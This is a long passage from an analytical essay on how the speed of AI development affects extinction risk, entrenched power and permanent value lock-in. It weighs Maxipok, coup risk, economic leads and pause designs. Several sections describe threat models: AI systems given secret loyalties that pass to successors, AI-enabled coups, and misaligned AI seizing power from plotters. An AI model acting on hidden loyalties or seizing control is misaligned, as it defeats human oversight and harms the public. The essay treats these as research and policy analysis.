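An annual loss of half a percent, too small to notice in a given year, cuts the wait by 17 years and makes it right to accept a risk of extinction about six times higher. An annual gain of a tenth of a percent removes the launch date altogether. These effects are large because each further year adds very little safety towards the end of a long wait, so a slight trend in K can outweigh the added safety.

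K is unlikely to change at a steady rate for decades. In the *Better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, two people disagreed about when a pause would raise it most. One preferred an international pause in two years' time to one now, because by then AI could help people work on moral and strategic questions during the pause. In the examples they discussed, he thought this might make the pause ten times as beneficial. The other replied that some chances to improve the future exist only early in the transition to advanced AI, and that a first pause could make later ones easier to arrange. He also feared that without an early pause, AI would speed up science and the manipulation of people more than it sped up philosophy. They could disagree about timing even if they agreed about the risk of extinction.

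### Maxipok and the strong world government

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate a reversal with an imagined case called Strong World Government. In it, advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite under a strong central authority, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government reduces cultural and moral diversity and permanently increases authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

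With the world government, the future is worth 95% of Kb. Without it, the future is worth 99% of Kb, so forming the government is a mistake. Removing the 1% risk of extinction would justify losing at most 1% of the future's value, but the loss is 5%. If the risk had been 6%, forming the government would have been the better choice. It is a mistake only if the loss lasts, since a century of worse government would barely affect the value of a future of millions of years.

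Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of minimising the chance of existential catastrophe, the world government is the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Adding tyranny and irreversible collapse to the list of catastrophes therefore does not fully correct an analysis that counts only extinction.

To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi define it precisely: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is close to the best overall must be almost as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk.

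Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coined "existential eucatastrophe" with Ord, objects to this treatment in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He points out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, which can't be true or false. It should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow, and an example where it fails doesn't provide a better rule. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue fairly convincingly against their strong version of Maxipok, then recommend other priorities without showing that pursuing them would work better.

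This is a fair complaint about Maxipok as general advice. Strong World Government is also a deliberately simplified example, in which everyone knows the size of the permanent loss, as real governments would not. But someone assessing one particular policy doesn't need a general rule. If there is evidence about how that policy affects K, it would be strange to ignore it because Maxipok usually works. Moorhouse similarly treats Maxipok as one possible approximation to maximising expected value, to be judged by its accuracy.

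### Whether futures fall into two groups

MacAskill and Assadi think the best defence of Maxipok is a claim they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and nothing anyone does can move the future outside them. If people can affect which cluster the future ends up in, and differences within each cluster are small, almost all the good anyone can do for the future comes from avoiding the low-value cluster.

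Dichotomy would justify Maxipok, but it would not justify counting only extinction, because permanent tyranny would be in the bad cluster too.

The idea of two clusters fits how long humanity lasts better than how well it fares. MacAskill's comment in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a forum discussion of a model by Ord, treats the value of the future as its average quality multiplied by its duration. Duration plausibly falls into two clusters, since humanity may die out within a thousand years or survive for billions, but average quality could lie anywhere from the best possible to the worst.

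One of the three main arguments that quality also falls into two clusters is Bostrom's suggestion that decent societies converge. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be drawn towards achieving 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The future's value would depend on what he wants. He might learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid learning it so that his wishes would not change.

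A subtler argument for convergence is economic. People soon have enough comforts, but they can spend any amount of money on doing good. In an immensely rich civilisation, even people who care only a little about doing good might therefore spend nearly everything on it. But some selfish desires are just as hard to satisfy, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined desire for wealth has no limit either. People who sincerely want to do good can also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

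The second argument for Dichotomy is that there may be a fairly low limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with little suffering among animals or artificial beings. Intuitively, no future could be so much better that it would be worth giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. If this utopia is close to the limit, many surviving futures may be nearly as good as possible.

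For this to support Dichotomy, however, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, yet high enough that the world isn't near it already, or there would be little to gain from protecting the future. A ceiling on total value also makes today's choices depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, which seems absurd. If there are vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a curve that flattens out is almost straight over such a small range. People who believe in a ceiling would then act much like people who don't, although they would care more about losses than gains.

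The third argument is that the best use of resources may be enormously better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best thing "valorium". More precisely, the claim is that other likely good uses produce on average less than a thousandth as much value. A civilisation that made anything else would then have a future worth almost nothing compared with the excellent future it could have had by making valorium.

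There is little evidence about how much better the best experiences are than the rest. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a large gap. Research on perception points the other way, since the sensation of light, sound or weight grows more slowly than the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral state for the rest of the ten years. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better, the three days would be the right choice, but few people would find that obvious. But humans did not evolve to be happy, so the best possible experiences may be better than anyone can imagine, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about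 how much better they are.

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide up the resources of space. If those who want to make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, and if they control 31%, about 31%. The same is true if some societies converge on the best way of life and others don't. K then varies smoothly with the distribution of power, which a change of pace could affect. This reply is strongest when there are few groups. If thousands of independent groups each held a small share, their differences would tend to average out, and only a change that favored a whole class of them would affect K much.

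Their other general reply is that nobody knows which of these views is correct. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth range of outcomes should expect a mixture of the two, which has plenty of intermediate values. The exception is if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Suppose one theory says that the best use of resources is ten times better than the rest, and another says it is a thousand times better. On some ways of comparing theories, the second should dominate the decision even if it is less likely. But by the same reasoning, a theory with a multiple of a hundred thousand should dominate that one, a theory with a multiple of ten billion should dominate that, and so on. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that these ways of comparing theories give too much weight to extreme possibilities.

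Their replies are convincing against strict Dichotomy. They don't show that the speed of AI development has much effect on K, or whether the effect is positive or negative. Each proposal needs its own evidence on both points.

### Whether the worst lock-ins already count as catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt also finds strict Dichotomy implausible, but he has more sympathy for a weaker version. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably hold the future back would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore already count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would mean trying to avoid them. He admits exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't, but he thinks the weaker version could still be enough to guide many decisions.

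The arithmetic of the reversal condition gives him some support. A 3.2% loss in K would cancel the benefit of the slowdown that cuts extinction risk from 10% to 7%. A lock-in that destroys 95% of the future's value would cause that loss if the slowdown made it only 3.4 percentage points more likely. A lock-in that destroys 10% would have to become 32 points more likely. Mild lock-ins therefore matter mainly when a policy makes them very likely, as in Strong World Government, where the loss is certain.

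If Cotton-Barratt is right, analysts who count every existential catastrophe will seldom reach badly wrong conclusions about pace. But his argument makes counting only extinction look worse. The lock-ins he describes destroy more than 90% of the future's value but leave people alive, so an extinction-only analysis gives them no weight.

His argument also depends on how catastrophe is defined. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. Forethought sets a much lower threshold, counting a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the best feasible future. Suppose K would have been 10%, but a regime leaves humanity with a twentieth of that. The future is then worth 0.5% of the best feasible one, which is a catastrophe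 for Cotton-Barratt and Ord and survival for Forethought. Two people could both follow Maxipok and disagree about a slowdown that made this regime more likely, because they define catastrophe differently. If they added trajectory impact, they would get the same total under either definition, provided they valued the regime at 0.5% whether or not they called it a catastrophe.

### Futures worse than extinction

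So far, every surviving future has been worth at least as much as extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values, and even a small probability of one can change the result. In the invented example with a K of 0.50, suppose the slowdown moved one percentage point of probability from widely shared power to a future as bad as the best one is good, with a value of −1. K would fall to 0.4825, just enough to make the slowdown a mistake. If the bad future had a value of −10, moving about 0.15 percentage points would be enough.

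If K is negative, survival is bad on average and existential impact changes sign. Suppose K is −0.10 and the slowdown again raises the chance of survival from 90% to 93%. If nothing else changes, expected value falls from −0.090 to −0.093. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if it also improves K by more than 3.2%, to above −0.097. The timing rule no longer works in its proportional form, because dividing by a negative K reverses the inequality and postponing a future that is bad on average becomes a benefit.

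How likely this is depends partly on moral views. Greaves notes that people who give far more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness are less likely to think that early extinction would be bad. Others reach the same conclusion because of what humans do to animals. Such people may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a disaster, in which case an analysis that counts only extinction leaves out the danger that matters more to them.

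The idea that value has an upper limit creates a special problem here, because there seems to be no matching lower limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings in lifelong agony. A hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, even though a utopia ten times larger may not seem ten times better. On that view, someone facing the smaller hell should accept a gamble between the larger hell and a painless end only if the chance of the painless end is more than 90%.

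If there is a low ceiling on how good a future can be but no floor on how bad, the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a common-sense utopia is already close to the ceiling, filling all of those systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gave such a future more than about one chance in 10²² would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi use this result to show that a ceiling can't be used to defend Maxipok. It could also be a reason to doubt any view that combines a low ceiling with no floor, since no one can estimate a probability that small.

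Published estimates of K mostly leave this issue out. Forethought assumes the future is good on average. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill omitted negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

Negative futures also matter when K is positive, because they make some existential catastrophes worse than others. The expected value of the future becomes P × K plus (1 − P) × C, where C is the average value of the futures that count as catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, and a policy would replace it with a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny worth −1. If K is 0.50, the policy lowers expected value from 0.45 to 0.35. Under maxipok, the two options are equally good, since the total risk of existential catastrophe is 10% either way. Under an extinction-only analysis, the policy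 is much better because it eliminates the risk of extinction.

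## How the pace of AI affects who holds lasting power

Power is entrenched when a person, group, company or state has control that others can no longer remove or check. In the invented example with a K of 0.50, moving three percentage points of probability from widely shared power to entrenched power cancelled the benefit of a slowdown. Whether a real slowdown would shift probability this way depends on how people gain such control, and on whether extra time helps them or their opponents. Bostrom grants that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, might gain far more than everyone else, and that who builds AGI may be correlated with when it is built. But he puts these questions outside the scope of his paper and leaves them out of his launch dates.

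### Why a few people could be enough

Rulers depend on soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both, and any of these groups can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could weaken this check. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson describes three threats. Plotters could turn an existing military's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

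*Extreme power concentration*, a research profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a military coup might work. Developers might train military systems to obey a head of state instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to the next generation they help build. Or a country with a large advantage in hacking might take over many military systems at once. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, partly because so many people would have to go along with them. But in several past coups elsewhere, a few battalions were enough once the plotters had persuaded other forces not to intervene.

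A group could also gain control without a coup. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens do the work and pay the taxes. If AI companies came to supply most government revenue, that reason would disappear, and the owners of those companies would gain influence at voters' expense. With AI, large projects would also need fewer willing participants. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, any of whom could have quit or talked about the work.

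80,000 Hours acknowledges that seizing one government falls far short of controlling the world. The new rulers' power lasts only if they can hold off their opponents at home and abroad, perhaps by using AI systems to enforce their rules indefinitely.

The danger also overlaps with AI takeover. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters couldn't easily use other people to control the AI and would have to trust it. If so, a pace that makes coups more likely lowers P as well as K.

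### What a six-month lead is worth

Davidson counts rapid AI progress as a risk factor for a coup. The simplest reason is that a given lead covers a larger share of a faster transition. A six-month lead is a third of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence if that transition takes 18 months, but only a ninth if it takes 54. In the slower case, the leading developer has a much smaller advantage at any given moment and is less likely to have overwhelming capabilities while its rivals have nothing comparable.

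This works only if the lead stays at six months when the transition takes longer. The lead would stay the same if the rival were copying the leader and needed six months to reproduce each advance, whatever the pace. But if a rule cuts everyone's rate of research by two thirds, work that would have taken the rival six months takes 18, and the rival remains a third of the transition behind.

| What stays the same when progress slows | Lead in an 18-month transition | Lead in a 54-month transition |
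|---|---|---|
| The time a rival needs to copy an advance | 6 months, or one third | 6 months, or one ninth |
| The amount of research separating them | 6 months, or one third | 18 months, or one third |

In the second row, the slowdown triples the time during which the leader alone has the finished system.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, once overlooked this distinction. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progress were fairly gradual. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for domination during the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are common.

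In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (short for "decisive strategic advantage"), he called this argument importantly flawed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind represents published research and other progress that everyone shares.

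Kokotajlo's correction weakens the case for slowing down to prevent domination, because fast shared progress also erodes leads. The correction matters less if one developer makes most of its discoveries itself. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead to dominate. He also agreed with a commenter that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as AI research, which would let a leader keep more ideas secret than in earlier periods of rapid change.

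Leaks are the main reason to expect a universal slowdown to narrow the gap. Suppose a rival starts behind by six months of full-speed research, and leaks, hiring and imitation close 5% of the remaining gap each month, regardless of the pace of research. The gap would shrink to 2.4 months of research after 18 months and 0.4 after 54. But leaks may not continue at that rate. A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that they will fall sharply once AI systems replace human researchers, because no people who know the secrets will be left to sell them. If that is right, a slowdown before AI research is automated would spread capabilities more than an equally long slowdown afterwards.

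### When a lead becomes permanent

A rival that is behind for 18 months may still catch up. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers how a leader could prevent this by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Its growth rate then rises with the size of its economy. If Y₀ is its starting output and k measures the strength of this feedback, output after t years is

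Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

If k is 0.05, two economies with outputs of 2 and 1 start out growing at 10% and 5% a year. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.3, and after nine years they are 20 and 1.8. The larger economy is then 11 times the size of the smaller one, whereas it would have stayed twice as large if both had grown exponentially at the same rate. Halving k would double the time needed to reach this ratio but would not prevent it.

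Davidson argues that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade grow together and the others could otherwise form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. Davidson finds the objection that this would be difficult fairly convincing, since American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. A small group that had staged a coup or an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states might make that effort.

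Even a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output when settling the solar system became possible might take 90% of the resources there, and other countries could not win them back later by catching up in technology.

In the essay's example, the value of a company's lead in AI depends on how many times its capital can double before the lead ends. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, then have nine months before a competitor caught up. If its capital doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. With yearly doubling, it would own only $1.7 trillion. Davidson expected capital to double about once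 a year just after AGI, so he thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world this way. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible after rapid software improvements.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates when one economy's lead over another lasts. It models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, which generates data and income, and the income pays for more hardware. Imitation and delays in investment work against this cycle. A companion post with the same title reports results for 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40–60% of them, depending partly on how long the initial advantage lasted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing.

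These percentages are shares of the combinations Sytsma tried. Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so the percentages are not probabilities that anyone will gain lasting power. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that developers have solved the problem of controlling it. One country could also dominate without a small group ruling it. 80,000 Hours gives no number, but it considers some of the mechanisms behind extreme concentration of power "decently likely" and says that the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most.

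Sytsma's findings about timing may be more useful. A follower does much better by responding while the economic gap is small than by waiting until it is large. The follower can often delay or avoid domination if the leader's advantage comes from accumulating capital and data, but can do little if it comes from AI rapidly improving AI and that process has already begun. Extra time is therefore worth more to rivals before rapid improvement begins than after.

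### Time for courts, voters and rivals

Institutions that check power take time to act. The United States holds congressional elections every two years, so an 18-month transition could begin and end without one. A 54-month transition would include at least two, and at least one presidential election. 80,000 Hours warns that with very fast progress, elections might continue but happen too rarely to have much influence. Courts also need time to hear cases, and legislatures to learn what companies are doing and write laws about it.

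MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some safeguards, including agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only before AI progress accelerates. This makes sense for power-sharing in particular, because each developer or country has a reason to accept a deal that protects the losers while it could still be one of them, but no longer has that reason once it has won.

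A slowdown in AI development is much more likely to reduce the danger of a lasting concentration of power if it begins while governments still depend on their citizens. If it began after AI had replaced most workers and many soldiers, citizens would have lost much of their ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. Further delay would then give the owners of existing AI systems more years to extend their influence. They could lobby against safeguards or remove inconvenient ones.

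### Slowdowns that concentrate power

Rules that slow AI development also affect who holds power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, argues that safety rules could restrict the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, which could make those groups more powerful than any state. The essay recommends openness instead, including support for models that anyone can download and modify.

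Its argument applies best to licensing. If a licence requires expensive tests and a large legal staff, established companies can afford one but their challengers may not be able to, which protects the leaders' position. A cap on the size of training runs also slows AI down, but it erodes the leaders' position because it holds back only the developers close to the limit, who are the richest, while everyone else can continue to catch up.

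The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, is less worried about domestic regulators. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points out that a regulator can stop or approve AI development without controlling any AI. The American aviation authority, for example, certifies planes without building them, and many companies still make planes. He accepts that the power to approve a technology is worth worrying about, but governments already have it.

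Exemptions for the armed forces are more dangerous. Bostrom lists a national security exemption among the ways a pause could do harm, because it would push AI work out of civilian companies and into the military. He expects this to reduce transparency and democratic oversight and to raise the risk of AI-assisted coups. A pause with this exemption would widen the gap between the AI available to soldiers and to civilians, and soldiers are best placed to carry out a coup.

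Bostrom also lists the possibility that governments create a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, which shifts the future in a totalitarian direction. A longer pause requires a stronger apparatus. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but as algorithms improve, developers can do the same work with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader after a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

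Algorithmic progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI systems did the research. Either way, enforcers would eventually have to watch small groups of researchers as well as large buildings. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be confident that no secret project exists "extremely scary". He thinks a broad coalition could enforce a pause for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that algorithmic progress may make a pause lasting decades impossible. A short pause needs far less surveillance, an advantage that a calculation based only on extinction risk would miss.

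### Four ways of slowing down

A slowdown can therefore make entrenched power more or less likely, depending on who slows down and what they slow.

| Kind of slowdown | Chance of entrenched power | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slows down | Falls | Rivals narrow the gap or institutions use the time, and no single power is needed to enforce the rule |
| Only the leader slows down | Falls at first, but rises if a less accountable rival overtakes it and pulls away | The leader's margin is longer than its pause |
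| A central authority enforces the slowdown | Rises | The authority also controls the most capable AI, or keeps its emergency powers |
| Only deployment is delayed | Rises | Development continues, and outsiders cannot inspect or use the systems |

If everyone voluntarily agrees to slow down, no one has to build a dominant enforcer, and legislatures get more time. But the agreement could freeze the leader's advantage. Letting followers continue up to a common limit would work better, although the leader would then have less reason to sign.

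When only the leader slows down, it can use up its lead and resume before anyone overtakes it, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This reduces the leader's advantage without creating a new authority, although racing to gain the lead may already have concentrated power. If the leader pauses for longer than its lead allows, the outcome depends on who overtakes it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) formally models when competing states deploy a technology before making it safe. In the model, if the states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. A pause long enough to let it catch up could therefore end its restraint.

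Central enforcement is hardest to make safe at the international level, where there is no neutral regulator. Inspectors would need to see how a new system works before approving it, and if they included citizens of rival states, the developer's government would expect its secrets to leak. Carlsmith sees two main ways around this, and both have drawbacks. The countries could share all their secrets, which would remove the leader's advantage but could merge their work into one giant project. Or one coalition could impose limits on everyone else and approve its own systems, which would give it both the best AI and the power to deny it to others. Separate oversight bodies, public reporting and expiry dates would help, but the concentration of power remains one of his central concerns about restraint.

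The last case is close to Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Such a pause would widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. If a company normally releases models three months after finishing them, a nine-month pause would leave the public a year behind, provided the company kept improving its systems. Commercial competition usually narrows this gap, because companies that sell their best models give many people similar capabilities.

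A pause in deployment also covers the period when insiders would have the best opportunity to plant secret loyalties or plan a coup. Developers would have to keep the system running, because the pause is for safety research on it. The danger would be smaller if capabilities also stopped advancing, if outside inspectors could see what the system was doing, and if no one person could direct it. A strict pause would also stop a company from using the system to build factories and robots, as one does in Davidson's scenario. But these safeguards would not change the extinction risk in Bostrom's calculation, so the calculation gives no reason to insist on them.

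### Whether a faster democracy prevents something worse

The main power-related argument for speed is that someone may gain lasting dominance anyway, and it would be better if that were a democracy. If democratic countries restrain their developers and an authoritarian government doesn't, that government could end up with permanent military and economic superiority. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. Davidson's analysis gives this some economic support, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and so together meet his first condition for outgrowing everyone else. An alliance would also share power more widely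 than a single government would.

The argument depends on the winning country staying democratic, which is doubtful because a fast race also makes it easier for a small group to seize that country from within. For example, a democracy might have an 80% chance of finishing first if it races and a 60% chance if it slows down. If slowing down also carries a 10% chance that a small group takes control of the country after it wins, the chance of a democratic outcome is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%. Racing is better only if it keeps the chance of such a takeover below 32.5%, since 0.80 × 0.675 is also 54%. There are no good estimates of these probabilities, but anyone who argues for racing has to show both that it keeps the country ahead and that it leaves the country's own checks on power mostly intact.

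The argument also assumes that the rival will race whatever happens. Carlsmith gives an example in which it might not. The chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries would have imposed. The next table also assumes that extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country is worth 1, and the order that results if neither rushes is worth the average of the two countries' orders. It further assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

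| What the two countries do | Counting extinction only | Rival's order worth 0.5 | Rival's order worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only one's own country rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first two columns of figures, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and rush if it expects its rival to rush. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. An agreement could last without much enforcement, because neither side would gain by breaking it as long as it trusted the other. In the last column, each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither rushed than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need inspections and penalties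 to last.

With these figures, the change comes when a government values its rival's order at about 11% of its own. An analysis that counts only extinction would therefore overstate how stable a voluntary slowdown is between governments that see each other's rule as almost worthless. Such governments would need a strong enforcer, which would make entrenched power more likely. An agreement that guaranteed each side a share of power after AGI would make losing the race less bad for each, and so reduce the enforcement needed.

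## How the pace of AI affects which values become permanent

Any group that took control of the world in the past would have lost it eventually, because its leaders would have died and their successors would have wanted different things. If that always remains true, it hardly matters for the long-term future who is in power when advanced AI arrives. Critics of attempts to improve that future object that the effects of present actions will fade over thousands or millions of years, except for extinction, which would leave nobody to reverse it. If they are right, pace can't change K much, and an extinction-only analysis is good enough.

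In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill agrees that history has been in constant flux, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Past change happened because rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably pursued their goals after their deaths. Inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. Advanced AI might remove most of these causes within a few decades.

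MacAskill also doubts that extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50%, there would be a 25% chance that nobody replaced humanity. Preventing extinction would then be worth a quarter as much as if no replacement were possible, assuming the replacements did as well as humans would have done.

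This would also make it easier for a slowdown to do more harm than good. In the earlier example, where a slowdown cut extinction risk from 10% to 7%, a 3.2% fall in K cancelled the benefit. If extinction left behind three quarters of the value of survival, a fall of about 0.8% would cancel it. Nobody can test these guesses about evolution and aliens, but treating extinction as a total loss is also a guess.

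### Enforcing a constitution indefinitely

The most detailed account of how values could become permanent is *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published in 2022. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power chooses a constitution, which can be as complicated as it likes, and takes four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
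2. It gives the AGI the means. The AGI might run the country, or all military and police systems might obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building armed systems that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goal.

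Human institutions have no equivalent of the last step. American judges have to work out what the founders meant, whereas this government could ask its own founders, which MacAskill compares to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose ten sites each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing their copy, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies every year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 10²⁰, or about one in a hundred billion over a billion years. A failure that hits every site at once, such as a war, a revolt, or a flaw in the original, is much more dangerous.

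The first step is the weakest, because developers can't yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goal they intend. Even an AGI that kept its goal perfectly would have to apply old words to situations its makers never imagined, so life under the constitution could still change a great deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for such change, because they define a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome, previously very uncertain, has narrowed to a much smaller set of likely possibilities.

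This could also happen without a world government. One country could lock in its own constitution, and the effects would be permanent if it later dominated the others or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that their armed AI systems enforced, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm their goals. MacAskill thinks both sides might want some treaties of this kind to avoid war.

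Other technologies could preserve values without a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might instead design subjects who approved of the regime, so he wouldn't need to spy on them. Free societies face a milder version of the problem. Moral progress may depend on new generations who don't fully share their parents' views, and it could stop if people built the morality of their own time into every new mind. People might also edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence.

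### Early claims to space

Values can also last because nobody can dislodge the people who hold them. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why a star system might be much easier to defend than to attack: the distances are enormous, a target light years away is hard to hit, dust clouds could protect the defender, and the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If defense is that much easier, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

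How the stars are divided would then have permanent effects. If groups could keep whatever they reached first, most of the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favor the richest. Even a carefully designed allocation could contain mistakes, which would also be permanent.

Settlement of other star systems might begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. The assumption that defenders would have the advantage is harder to support. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them, and nobody knows what weapons an advanced civilisation would have.

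Lock-in could begin before any of this technology exists. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is his own judgment and doesn't come from a model.

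MacAskill says that to answer the objection, an effect must be avoidable, last, and predictably make the future better or worse. His mechanisms give good reasons to think effects could last, but they are less helpful for predicting whether a given effect would be good or bad. Immortal leaders, for instance, might become wiser with experience or never change their minds. He is most persuasive about dictators, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

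### The date of AI and the date of lock-in

A slowdown postpones AGI, but it may not postpone lock-in, which could come at the same time or decades later. Suppose that AGI is five years away and lock-in eight. A two-year change could then have any of these effects:

| What changes | AGI arrives | Lock-in happens | Years with AGI before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 |
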